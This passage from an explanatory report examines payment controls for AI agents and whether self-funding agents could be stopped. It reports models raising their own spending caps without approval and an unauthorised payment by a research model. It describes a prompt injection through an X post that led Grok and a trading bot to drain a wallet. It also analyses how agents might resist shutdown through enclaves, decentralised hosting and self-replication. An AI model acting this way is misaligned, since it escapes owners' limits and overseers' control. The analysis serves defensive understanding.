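A third provider, Cobo, groups an agent's permissions and limits into what it calls a pact. According to Cobo's *Spend limits*, the software first checks whether the agent may perform this kind of operation, then checks the other rules, and finally the amounts. It repeats these checks for every operation.

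These checks have gaps. Circle's transfer limits count USDC and EURC, its euro stablecoin, although the wallets can hold other tokens. A list of permitted smart contracts may also not restrict who gets paid. If the list includes the contract that runs USDC, the agent can authorise any address to draw USDC from the wallet, unless a separate rule on recipients prevents it.

Such an authorisation, known as an allowance, lets the other party withdraw money later, up to a set amount, without a new signature from the wallet. When an agent grants an allowance through Circle's service, Circle counts the full amount against the agent's limits. But a new policy doesn't cancel existing allowances, and their holders can use them without going through Circle. A firm that tightens its agent's limits should therefore check for old allowances too.

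A spending cap also fails if the agent can change it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap without the owner's approval in at least one run. Cobo fixes its limits once a pact is active, which is safer than letting anyone with the right credentials edit them. But the owner can't tighten a fixed limit when something looks wrong, so they need another way to end the arrangement early.

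### What a cap saves: an illustrative example

Suppose the translation agent's wallet holds $2,000 and its policy allows $25 a day. If an attacker or a fault in the agent spends the full allowance on things the firm doesn't want, and nobody notices for seven days, the firm loses at most 7 × $25 = $175. Without a cap, it could lose the whole $2,000 in the first minute.

In general, the most an agent can lose is the smaller of its balance and the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before someone intervenes. A cap therefore gives the operator more time to notice a problem, but it can't replace monitoring. At $25 a day, the wallet would be empty after 80 days. OpenAI took 91 days to find the unauthorised payment made by its research model in June 2026, and a firm that was equally slow would lose the whole balance despite the cap.

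The firm could set a weekly cap of $75, which would more than halve the loss if the seven days fall within one accounting week. It could limit the payee list to the model provider and the cloud company. A thief then couldn't send the money to their own address, though the agent could still waste it on computing that nobody needs. The firm could also move most of the $2,000 into a separate wallet and top up the agent's wallet once a week.

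These controls can delay legitimate work. If a large order needs $40 of model use in one afternoon and the daily cap is $25, the agent stops at $25 and the customer waits until the next day or until someone raises the limit. The firm should set the cap a little above what the agent spends on an ordinary busy day, but it can't know that amount until the agent has run for some time. Until then, the cap should be too low rather than too high, because the firm can usually make up for a late translation more easily than it can recover stolen money.

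The calculation also assumes that every payment goes through the policy. Someone who obtains the private key can bypass a cap in the wallet's software by signing with other software.

### Owockibot's leaked key

An agent called Owockibot lost about $2,100 in February 2026 after its private key leaked. The sum is small and close to the balance in the example, but larger wallets work the same way. The key to an ordinary blockchain address can't be changed like a password, so the only remedy after a leak is to move whatever is left to a new address before the thief takes it.

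The most dependable limit on the damage from such a leak is the amount of money at the address, which is the strongest argument for keeping the main funds elsewhere, as Fortune proposes. The leak also supports the decision by Circle and Coinbase to keep keys away from the model, because an agent can't reveal a key it has never seen. Someone could still persuade the agent, or the service that signs for it, to make a payment.

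### The two Bankr thefts

Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions, suffered two thefts in May 2026. The first involved no stolen key. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker used a post on X to manipulate both xAI's chatbot Grok and Bankr's trading bot. The trading bot transferred tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of a wallet linked to Grok.

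Grok had a wallet because Bankr automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with its bot. A Bankr developer cited in The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* said that whoever runs an X account controls its wallet, and that neither Bankr's staff nor xAI's controlled this one. In practice, Bankr's bot treated a public reply from Grok as an order from the wallet's owner, so anyone who could get Grok to post the right words could spend the wallet's money.

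An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies, but the latest version lacked that protection. The developer reported that 80 per cent of the money had come back, and Bankr has since restored the block. It also advised people who run agent wallets to disable orders sent through replies on X. A daily cap or a list of approved payees would have reduced the loss even without the block, since neither depends on recognising a malicious message.

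The second theft is harder to interpret. On May 19, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the company halted all swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to reimburse every victim. Bankr had not confirmed how much was stolen, but The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000, though some of that may have come from elsewhere.

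Yu attributed the theft to the same misplaced trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, and both outlets repeated his explanation. His post, which The Merkle reproduces, shows that he took the explanation from a reply by the bot. The bot's reply is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of an incident without any information about it. One of the victims, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account and suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys.

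Bankr's advice fits his suspicion somewhat better. It told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones with a new recovery phrase on a clean device, and move any remaining assets there. Those steps would be necessary if the keys had leaked, but excessive if someone had only fooled the bot. But Bankr may have been cautious, and the cause remains uncertain.

Whichever explanation is right, Bankr, as the company in the middle, could stop all trading through its service at once. This protected customers from further bad orders but also locked out those whose wallets were safe, and it would not have stopped a thief who already had the keys. Bankr could also promise to repay people from its own funds, which no blockchain does. Users of an agent that alone controls its key would have had no company to halt trading or promise to repay them.

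### Who keeps what the agent earns

So far the money has belonged to the operator or its customers. If an agent earns its own income, another question is how much of it the developer can access. Qu and colleagues set out three models for agents that copy themselves.

In the first arrangement, each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns. The developer gets no income and has no control over the money, so it can't cut off funds to a copy that misbehaves. Theft is easier to contain, because a thief who takes one copy's key gets only that copy's balance.

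In the second, the developer sets up one wallet that all the copies pay into and draw from. The developer profits from their work and can cut off their funds, but how reliable this control is depends on the signing arrangement, which Qu and colleagues do not specify. If every copy has the full key, any copy, or anyone who steals the key from one, could empty the wallet before the developer does. The developer has much more control if it keeps the main key and gives the copies limited permissions.

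The third model is a form of taxation. Each copy has a private wallet for its running costs and a second wallet that it shares with the developer. Once the private balance passes a threshold, the copy transfers a fraction of the surplus to the shared wallet. With a threshold of $500 and a rate of 40 per cent, for example, a copy with $2,000 would transfer 40 per cent of $1,500, or $600, and keep $1,400. (The figures are illustrative.)

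This gives the developer an income but little control. The developer can spend what is in the shared wallet, but the copy can keep paying its bills from the private one. The developer can't raise the tax rate unless the program allows it, and an agent able to rewrite its own code might stop paying. The developer would notice a missed payment, but couldn't tell from outside whether the copy had changed its code or earned too little.

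Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets and taxation to appear before fully independent copies, because both pay the developer. That seems likely, but the two arrangements differ in how much control they give the developer. With a shared wallet, it can cut off the copies' money when they cause harm, whereas under taxation it may continue to profit from copies whose spending it can't stop.

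## How are an agent's payments authorised, settled and reversed?

A spending policy determines whether an agent's wallet signs a payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. Suppose the translation agent pays $12 for a glossary of legal terms that never arrives. The firm authorised the purchase and the right seller received the money, but the firm now wants it back. Authorisation, settlement and reversal are separate, and a payment system can do one well and another poorly.

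The agent could pay by card or with a stablecoin. Banks can already decline and reverse card payments, and the new card schemes for agents add better proof of what the user approved. The main stablecoin scheme, x402, lets software pay a seller directly over the web, but nobody in it can force a refund.

### Signed mandates

When an agent clicks "buy" online, the click isn't evidence that the user wanted the item, as the user's own click would be. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) therefore relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has approved. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that process the payment. Both contain a code computed from the seller's signed order, so nobody can attach the approval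 to a different order.

A user who is present sees the final order and signs both mandates. A user who will be away signs "open" mandates, which set conditions instead of approving one order. The translation firm could, for example, let its agent spend up to $15 at either of two glossary sellers before midnight. Once the agent finds a glossary, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. The seller and the payment companies then check the order against the firm's conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also includes total budgets and limits on how often an agent can reuse a mandate. If a company's software doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat the condition as unmet.

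The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires software without a language model to show the user the mandate, obtain consent and carry out every check. But to prevent an agent from using the same open mandate for two orders, it relies on a rule that the agent must not present the mandate again unless the first attempt has failed. A manipulated agent might ignore that rule, so payment companies should keep their own record of used mandates, as they must anyway to enforce a budget.

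A mandate's value as evidence also depends on who signed it. The user can sign with their own credential, or the company that supplies the agent can sign for them after getting their consent on its own screen. The second method is probably easier for users, but everyone else must then trust the company's word about what the user saw. In a dispute over an agent's mistake, that company may have an interest in the outcome.

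Any one of several parties can stop the $12 payment before it goes through. The seller can reject the order or require the user to come back and confirm it. The company that stores the user's card details can refuse to release them, and the bank that issued the card can decline the charge. Any of them can also demand an extra check, such as a confirmation in the user's banking app.

Mandates are less useful after the payment. AP2 suggests that a card network could compare the signed mandate with the details of a dispute, but it leaves the rules for deciding disputes to others. The comparison would help if the firm had authorised a legal glossary and the agent had bought a medical one, but it would help little if the glossary never arrived, because the firm and the seller would agree on what the agent ordered and paid.

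In April 2026, Google contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) said it would draw on Google's work and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that Google's protocol standardises how users give consent and pass it on, while Mastercard's standardises how others verify that consent as evidence.

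### Card tokens, refunds and chargebacks

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed a simpler scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT. When they approve a purchase, the card details go to the seller's payment provider, which returns a single-use token. The example in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* limits the token to one seller, one checkout session, a maximum amount and a set period. A thief who stole the token for the glossary could use it only to pay that seller, up to $12.

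The seller remains responsible for the order after an agent pays. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* states that OpenAI is not the "merchant of record", the business that formally makes the sale, and that the seller and its payment provider handle refunds and chargebacks. *Agentic commerce*, a guide from the payment processor Checkout.com, says the same about agent purchases in general. According to Stripe, the protocol also supports order updates, so a seller can notify the agent's software of a delivery or refund.

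A chargeback is a refund that the seller doesn't have to agree to. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, and the bank recovers the money from the seller's side through the card network. The seller can contest the chargeback with evidence, such as a record that the buyer downloaded the purchased file. A chargeback is slower than a refund, but it gives the buyer a remedy when the seller won't reply.

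The card networks' own programmes keep this system. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes Visa Intelligent Commerce and the Trusted Agent Protocol as extending existing fraud checks and authorisation to purchases that an agent starts. Visa acknowledges that its dispute rules assume a person who placed one identifiable order. Those rules should still work for a single purchase, such as a $12 glossary, but there is no agreed way to reverse a mistaken payment when agents make thousands of payments an hour, some of them to agents that pay further agents.

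### How x402 works

Web servers answer requests with numbered codes, such as 404 for a missing page. The web's designers set aside code 402, "Payment Required", in the 1990s, but it found little use. Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare built x402 around it, and the Linux Foundation now looks after the protocol. The translation agent would buy the glossary as follows:

1. The agent requests the glossary from the seller's server.
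2. The server replies with code 402 and a price of $12.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer $12 in stablecoins, and the agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf, checks that the authorisation is valid.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
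6. The server sends the glossary with a confirmation of the payment.

The agent needs no card and no account with the seller. According to Cloudflare, sellers don't have to use a facilitator, and the facilitator never holds the money. Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* explains that each signature covers a single transfer of a set amount, so it leaves no allowance for the seller to draw on later. The x402 specification also covers protection against replay, where someone tries to use the same authorisation twice.

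A seller can deliver before or after the payment settles. Coinbase's *API reference* lists checking and settling as separate operations, so a seller could send the glossary between them, but the wallet might then be empty when the seller tried to collect. If the seller waits for settlement, the buyer risks paying and receiving nothing. Polygon's *How it works* notes that some facilitators settle payments in batches for busy sellers, who presumably accept the occasional unpaid delivery in return for lower costs.

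Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain research company TRM Labs, points out that no person approves an x402 payment, so the process has no step where a payment could be held or queued for review. This is true of the protocol itself, but the operator's spending policy still applies at step 3. After step 5, the operator has no control over the money.

### Finality and escrow

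A blockchain payment is final once nobody can remove it from the record. Blockchains reach this point at different speeds. On some, the newest entries can still change, and a payment becomes more secure as later entries build on it. Once a payment is final, only something like Ethereum's hard fork over The DAO could undo it, and nobody will organise one to reverse a small purchase.

The seller can still give a refund by making a new payment to the buyer, but the buyer can't force one. Allen and colleagues observe that a conventional platform can reverse a fraudulent transaction, whereas nobody can do so in a decentralised system. Finality benefits honest sellers, because a buyer who has received the glossary can't falsely deny it and take the money back. Sellers who accept cards face some false claims of this kind.

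Escrow is a compromise between the two. The buyer pays a third party or a smart contract, which passes the money to the seller after delivery or returns it after a deadline. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes adding escrow to Google's protocol, which authorises payments but does not hold money. The addition would cover proof of delivery, escrow instructions, deadlines and the transfer of disputes to whoever decides them. It is an early proposal, and there is no sign yet that sellers use it.

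It can be hard to decide whether the seller has delivered. Software can check that a file arrived on time. It can also check that the file is the one the parties agreed on, if they recorded a code computed from it beforehand. Judging the glossary's quality is much harder. The escrow also needs a rule for when nobody responds. If the money goes back to the buyer by default, a dishonest buyer can keep the glossary and say nothing. If it goes to the seller, an inattentive operator pays for a glossary that never arrived.

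A buyer could also check the seller's reputation before paying. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, defines public registries where agents can describe themselves and collect a record of past behaviour. Allen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because recording an agent's claims about itself does not make them true, and an agent gets a bad reputation only after someone has been harmed. Reputation systems also favour established sellers, so an honest newcomer may struggle to make its first sale.

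### A $12 glossary that never arrives

In the card version, the firm has a debit card and has signed open mandates for the purchase. In the x402 version, the agent pays from its own wallet and the seller settles before delivering. The third version uses a stablecoin with an escrow that returns the money unless there is proof of delivery.

| Stage | Card: who has the $12 | x402: who has the $12 | Stablecoin with escrow: who has the $12 |
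|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | The firm's bank | The agent's wallet | The agent's wallet |
| The agent authorises the payment | The firm's bank, which sets it aside | The agent's wallet | The agent's wallet |
| The payment settles | The seller, through its payment provider | The seller | The escrow |
| The glossary doesn't arrive | The seller | The seller | The escrow |
| Who can recover the money | The firm, through a refund or chargeback | The firm, only if the seller agrees | The firm, once the deadline passes |
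| Who probably bears the loss | The seller | The firm | Nobody |

The card protects the firm only if someone notices that the glossary is missing and complains in time. If the seller has disappeared, its payment provider usually has to cover the chargeback. If the seller persuades the bank that it delivered the glossary, the firm loses the $12. The firm may also decide that disputing the charge isn't worth an employee's time.

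With x402, the firm is most likely to get the file or a refund if the failure was an accident, because a seller whose server crashed after payment has good reason to send one or the other. A dishonest seller has no such reason and would be hard to pursue, because the firm may know only the seller's web address and blockchain address, and a legal claim would cost far more than $12.

Sellers normally pay for this protection through card fees, which they may pass on to their customers. An illustrative fee of 30 cents plus 3 per cent would come to 66 cents on the $12 glossary. A seller that accepted x402 could charge $11.34 and earn the same, ignoring the small blockchain fee. If chargebacks always succeed, the firm is better off with the lower price only if fewer than 5.5 per cent of its purchases fail, or about one in eighteen. That is a reasonable bet only with a seller it knows. On a 14-cent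 purchase, the card fee would be about 30 cents, more than twice the price.

### How much agents actually spend

Anyone can count x402 payments, because blockchains are public, but it is much harder to tell which ones come from agents. A scheduled script or a developer testing a server leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge began with every payment that known facilitators had settled on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025, then removed those that didn't look like trade.

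| Payments counted, May 2025 to September 2026 | Value |
|---|---|
| All payments found | $52.7 million |
| Without payments to oneself, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers | $25.62 million |
| Payers that could plausibly be agents | About $1.9 million |
| Payers that pass a stricter test | About $150,000 |

This analysis classes a payer as a plausible agent if its payments average under a dollar and vary in size. The stricter test also requires that the pattern continue for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Hodge separately estimates that the agents spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the lower total.

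The true figure could be higher. Hodge acknowledges that these tests mistake an agent for a script if it repeatedly buys one service at one price. The translation agent might well do that with its model provider. The true figure could also be lower, since a script that makes varied payments could be counted as an agent. But even the generous estimate is small for a protocol with almost 200 million payments.

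Much of the early activity was speculation. In late 2025, many payments were consistent with people creating "meme" tokens, which buyers hope to resell at a profit. In February, Hoang (2026) reported in *AI Agents Were Supposed to Power a New Economy on Blockchain* that the number of transactions had fallen by more than 90 per cent. Payments for AI services picked up again in mid-2026.

Other estimates come from the data company Artemis. Its figures for Visa show $15.0 million across 109.6 million x402 payments up to April 21, 2026, excluding payments that Artemis identified as tests or artificial trading. That averages about 14 cents per payment, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer scheme from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, settled about $25,000 across 115,000 payments in its first weeks, or about 22 cents each.

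Artemis's estimates of the artificial share vary widely. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports an average of 64 per cent of transactions between November 2025 and early February 2026, with a one-day peak of 90 per cent. Four Pillars' *Where you at, x402?* puts the share in the 20 per cent range, down from about 90 per cent in the early days, and Forkast gives about half. According to Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code*, Artemis found that more than 95 per cent of activity was "protocol signaling" rather than trade. Different dates and definitions may explain some of the variation. Outsiders can't reconcile the numbers, because Artemis keeps the details of its method secret to prevent evasion.

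The card schemes have no public record from which to make the same count, and known use of them is limited. Lumar, which rates how ready websites are for agents, found Google's protocol still in early pilots in July 2026, with no verified use in a live product by an outside company. OpenAI launched its protocol with Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT. The Keyword reports that only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants went live with it. OpenAI removed the feature on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

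Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) describes OpenAI's move towards helping people find products that they then buy elsewhere, with the protocol supplying product information. OpenAI still lets its shopping agents pay by card with the user's approval. But there is little evidence so far of demand for either cards or stablecoins from agents that buy without asking.

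### Do agents need blockchain payments?

In their survey, Allen and colleagues consider blockchain payments promising for agents, mainly because fees are low and an account doesn't need a human owner. But they conclude that supporters have mostly shown that such payments are possible, and still need to show with numbers that agents gain something over centralised alternatives.

Supporters of blockchain payments first point to lower fees. Visa, which has an interest in both card and blockchain payments, accepts that a fixed card fee makes little sense for purchases below a dollar, while newer blockchains settle a payment for a fraction of a cent. Earlier attempts at tiny online payments failed even when fees were low. Allen and colleagues blame the effort of repeatedly deciding whether a page was worth a few cents. An agent with a spending policy can make that decision instantly, so demand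 for such payments might now appear.

The fee argument is sound for single payments, but a seller could instead sell the agent $20 of credit and deduct each 14-cent request from the balance. With the illustrative fee used above, the card fee would be 90 cents, or about 0.6 cents for each of the 142 requests the credit covers. That is close to what a blockchain might charge, although the buyer has to trust the seller with the unused credit. The advantage of x402 is therefore clearest when an agent buys a little from many sellers it may never use again. Few payers in Hodge's data behave like this so far.

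The other reply, from *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, is that an agent can't become a customer in conventional finance on its own, because somebody has to open an account, pass identity checks and accept liability. On a blockchain, software can hold an address and start making payments immediately. The paper doesn't claim that this is safer, and it argues that agents should act only within limits for which someone remains accountable.

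The two kinds of payment are also converging. The Machine Payments Protocol can settle in ordinary money as well as on a blockchain, and Google's protocol can accompany an x402 payment. A firm that used Google's protocol with x402 would have signed proof of what it had authorised, but it would still have no chargeback.

Access is a minor benefit for the translation firm, which already has a bank account and has to pass the identity checks only once. Access matters far more to an agent that has no operator to open an account for it, but that agent would also have nobody to complain on its behalf if a glossary failed to arrive.

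## What makes an agent hard to stop?

An agent with no operator has nobody to claim its money back and nobody whom a court or an angry customer could order to switch it off. Whether anyone else could switch it off depends on the systems it runs on. Hu and Rong use "infrastructural hardness" to mean the degree to which these systems resist unilateral intervention, termination or collapse.

An agent is harder to stop when many independent machines run its code, when nobody can edit that code after launch, when only the agent can use its keys, and when its money doesn't depend on a single provider. It is also harder to stop when changing the rules requires wide agreement or when earlier choices have made later changes difficult.

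A system that resists intervention may still be unreliable. Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, but Allen and colleagues note that other blockchains have had several. If an agent depends on a blockchain that goes down, the agent stops too, even though nobody decided to stop it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes a small agent that ran for 2.36 days on a test version of the Solana blockchain. The blockchain rejected none of the agent's steps, but the agent's host had to resume it twice.

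### Who could intervene at each layer

Hu and Rong divide an agent and the systems under it into six layers. The physical network and the internet protocols carry the agent's messages. The blockchain records its payments and runs its smart contracts. Every validator (a computer that checks and records transactions) must repeat every computation on the blockchain, so a language model is far too large to run there and the agent needs a machine elsewhere. It may rent one through a decentralised computing market, where smart contracts assign work to processors that independent owners offer in return for tokens. On that machine, a TEE seals off the agent, which consists of the program, its memory, its keys and perhaps the model.

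| Layer | Who could intervene | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical network | Telecoms companies, and the states that regulate them | Cut off a data centre, though traffic elsewhere can take other routes |
| Internet protocols | Internet providers | Disconnect a customer, but not read encrypted traffic |
| Blockchain | A large majority of validators acting together | Change the rules, or keep the agent's transactions off the record |
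| Computing market | The owner of the machine | Switch it off without seeing what it is running |
| TEE | The processor's manufacturer, or a skilled attacker with access to the machine | Undermine the seal |
| Agent | Anyone to whom its code gives a stop command, and anyone who can manipulate its model | Stop it or change what it does |

Hu and Rong doubt that the parties in the middle layers can do as much as this table suggests. They argue that a validator can't censor a particular smart contract without breaking the network's rules, and that the owner of a machine can't inspect what runs in its TEE. The owner therefore can't identify the agent by looking inside, but can still stop it by shutting off the machine if they know the agent is running there. They may be able to find out, because smart contracts assign and pay for the work in these markets and could leave a public trail from the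 agent's address to its host.

The argument is stronger for validators. If one ignores the agent's payments, another can include them a little later, so blocking them permanently takes a coordinated majority. This assumes that the validators are independent, but Allen and colleagues observe that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only.

An agent needs all six layers to work at once, so one weak layer can stop it even if the others are strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any week. The agent then has about a 4 per cent chance of lasting a year, and making one layer perfect raises this only to about 7 per cent. Keeping the agent's money on the blockchain that is hardest to stop does little to keep the agent running if it still depends on one rented machine.

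### How a TEE seals a key

In the enclave version of the translation business, the agent generates its own private key from random numbers. The TEE hides the key from the machine's owner by preventing the operating system from reading the agent's memory, as it normally could.

The private key must also survive a restart, when the memory loses its contents. The usual method is sealing. The processor derives an encryption key from a secret built into the chip and a fingerprint of the program, a short code computed from the program's exact contents. The program uses this key to encrypt its private key and stores the result on an ordinary disk. After a restart, the same program on the same processor can derive the encryption key again and decrypt the file, but a different program can't because it would derive a different key.

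Sealing makes updates awkward. Correcting a single line of code changes the program's fingerprint, so the corrected program can't open the old file unless the designer planned for this. Some designs avoid the problem by accepting any program signed by the same developer. But that developer can then sign a new version that hands over the private key. Anyone who claims that a deployer can't touch an agent's money therefore has to explain who can update the program.

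### What attestation proves

Remote attestation uses the same kind of fingerprint as sealing. The processor signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint, and its manufacturer vouches for the signature. A customer of the translation agent can then compute a fingerprint from the published source code and compare the two.

A match shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. A program with a serious bug, or with a command that sends all its money to the deployer, gets the same valid attestation as a good program. Finding such a command requires reading the code, which most customers won't do.

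A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the agent makes good decisions. If the program sends each document to an outside model, the fingerprint covers the instruction to send it but not the model that answers. Allen and colleagues point out a similar limit for oracles, the services that bring outside data onto a blockchain. An oracle can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report was right.

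### How the seal can fail

TEEs mainly protect against hostile software, such as a compromised operating system, and much less against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. According to Allen and colleagues, newer TEEs for servers gave up some physical protection for speed and far more memory. Cloud companies therefore have to guard the hardware, and researchers are working on attestations that also show that a machine is in a secured data centre.

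Server TEEs protect poorly against someone with physical access to the machine. This is a bigger problem for sovereign agents than Hu and Rong acknowledge, because they suggest that an agent could run in a TEE on a volunteer's machine without anyone having to trust the volunteer, who would have that access. The key would be safer in a guarded data centre, but the company running it knows which machines it has and can switch them off. A sovereign agent needs both a key that nobody can extract and a host that nobody controls, and with current hardware, improving one tends to weaken the other.

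The agent's users also have to trust the hardware manufacturer. Hu and Rong write that manufacturers can't remotely access enclaves they have designed to be inaccessible. Allen and colleagues are less sure, because the hardware and the attestation system are opaque. The design doesn't prevent a manufacturer working with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake enclave. This wouldn't necessarily let anyone read an enclave that is already running. It would be more dangerous for an agent that shares its key with other enclaves after checking their attestations, because one of those enclaves could be the fake.

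Chip designers also make ordinary mistakes. One processor flaw let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using only software, the kind of attack trusted execution environments (TEEs) are designed to prevent.

These weaknesses are not a dependable way to stop an agent. Whoever breaks the seal gets the key and can take the money, and is probably more likely to be a thief than a regulator.

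Cryptography could replace some of this trust in hardware, but is still far too slow for language models. Multi-party computation, which some wallets use to split a key, can also run a model across several machines without revealing the user's text to any of them. The best system of this kind in the survey by Allen and colleagues takes about five minutes to produce each token, or fragment of a word, with a model of 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 600-token page of translation would take just over two days. The agent in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* uses cryptographic proofs to show that it computed each step correctly, but its neural network has only 416 weights.

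### What the agent still needs

Even if the seal holds and nobody can extract the key, the agent still needs a model, a host, an income and, usually, accounts on ordinary platforms.

A model provider can refuse to serve the agent. Qu and colleagues point to several sellers of model access that accept cryptocurrency, so one refusal might not stop it. The agent could also run an openly published model in its own enclave, because TEEs now extend to NVIDIA's graphics processors. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown from using a TEE at under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters. Running its own model would free the agent from model providers, but it would need a more expensive machine and couldn't use companies' unpublished models. Some providers now run their models inside TEEs so that they can't read their customers' text. If the translation agent used one of these providers, no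 supplier could see its work, although the provider could still cut it off.

Changing hosts is harder than changing models. A file sealed to one processor won't open on another, so the agent can't survive the loss of its machine unless a copy of its key is stored elsewhere. Each extra copy is another chance for the key to leak. An agent that keeps its key on a single machine avoids this risk but depends on that machine's owner.

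The agent must also keep earning. In an extended version of the Solana experiment from *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, the agent paid a charge on every cycle, and the blockchain accepted its next step only while its balance was above zero. A commercial host imposes much the same condition by billing the agent. An agent funded by sales of its own token needs people to keep buying the token, and one that holds stablecoins needs the issuer not to freeze them.

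That extended version also depended, less obviously, on a designated oracle. The oracle signed every piece of information the agent received about its surroundings, and the blockchain checked the signature. Whoever ran the oracle could have stopped the agent by declining to sign. So a single party may be able to stop an agent without controlling its key, code or payments.

An agent may also depend on accounts that other companies can close. Hu and Rong accept that an agent can be sovereign in one respect and not in another. It may have exclusive control of its funds and still lose its social-media account, as Truth Terminal could have. The translation agent can manage without social media, but customers have to be able to find its web page. If the company that registered its web address withdrew it, the agent would probably lose its business even though it kept its money.

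The claim that nobody can stop such an agent is therefore too broad. It is plausible that nobody can stop it from spending its money, provided that the enclave stays secure and the funds are in a token that no issuer can freeze. But any essential supplier can stop the agent from running unless the agent can replace that supplier in time, and a regulator could act through those suppliers.

### Persistence through copies

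Losing one machine matters less if the agent is already running on others. The condition Qu and colleagues set for their third level implies that the copies persist only if new ones appear faster than hosts remove old ones, so defenders don't have to find every copy at once. If there are ten copies, and each week three are added and four removed, none are left after ten weeks. If four are added and three removed each week, there are twenty after the same period.

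The example assumes that the weekly numbers stay constant, but they may change. If each copy has a 30 per cent chance per week of producing another and a 40 per cent chance of being removed, the number of copies falls by about a tenth each week on average. The average would be three or four copies after ten weeks and one after about 22 weeks, so the last few copies could take longer to disappear than the first example suggests.

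Only copies that work count towards the condition, and each one costs money to set up. A line of copies that merely breaks even can't replace its losses, so persistence requires a higher income than self-funding does. Suppose a new copy costs $60 and each of ten copies has $15 a week left after paying its bills. Together they can afford two and a half new copies a week, and the line will shrink if hosts remove three. (These figures are illustrative.)

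Copies of one program tend to behave alike, so a cloud company that has learned to recognise one might remove every copy on its servers in an afternoon. Qu and colleagues reply that copies can run with several providers and in several countries, and conclude that centralised control affects how common such agents are but not whether they exist. That conclusion seems too strong, because by their own condition a line of copies dies out if providers together remove copies fast enough. Providers in different countries might find that hard to coordinate, though.

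The evidence that AI models can copy themselves comes from controlled tests. In Anthropic's tests, published on October 12, 2026, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, but only in simplified conditions with some security steps removed (The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence that systems up to mid-2025 could do this in real conditions as "speculative". A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* knew of no case outside a test as of May 2026.

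Anthropic's tests concern models that take over other people's machines, so the copies would need neither an income nor an account with a cloud company. Hindustan Times' *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end* quotes the company's warning that such a system would be hard to shut down because there is "no centralized point to shut off". This suggests that removal would be slow, but the tests didn't measure whether copies would appear faster than defenders on real networks could remove them. Anthropic expects such systems to replicate slowly, which would make it easier for defenders to keep up.

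## Do agents that pay for and run themselves exist yet?

Probably no agent has yet earned enough by selling work to customers to keep even one copy of itself running, and none with a public record has shown that it can. A few have held large sums, but most of the money came from gifts or from people speculating on tokens. In the best-documented case, the developers kept a switch that could end any of the agents.

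### The break-even condition

To meet the break-even condition that Qu and colleagues set for a self-funding agent, the translation agent's income must cover its running costs. Suppose it earns $30 a day. It spends $22 on the model, $3 on its server and outside tools, $1 on transaction fees and $2 on translations that it has to redo. Its costs come to $28, which leaves a surplus of $2. (These figures are illustrative.)

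If the model provider raises its price by 10 per cent, the agent pays another $2.20 a day and the surplus becomes a loss of 20 cents. A 7 per cent fall in sales would also cause a loss. The agent could charge more or switch to a cheaper model, but it might then lose customers.

The fact that an agent is still running is weak evidence that it earns enough to cover its costs, because it may be spending money it already had. With $100 in reserve, the translation agent could lose 20 cents a day for 500 days, and a loss that small could go unnoticed. If its deployer gave it $500 at launch, it could run for more than two weeks without a single customer. The $50,000 that Marc Andreessen sent to Truth Terminal would cover the translation agent's costs for almost five years.

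The condition treats all revenue the same, so an agent can meet it during a craze for its token and fail it a month later. Income from customers is better evidence because it tends to continue as long as the work is worth the price.

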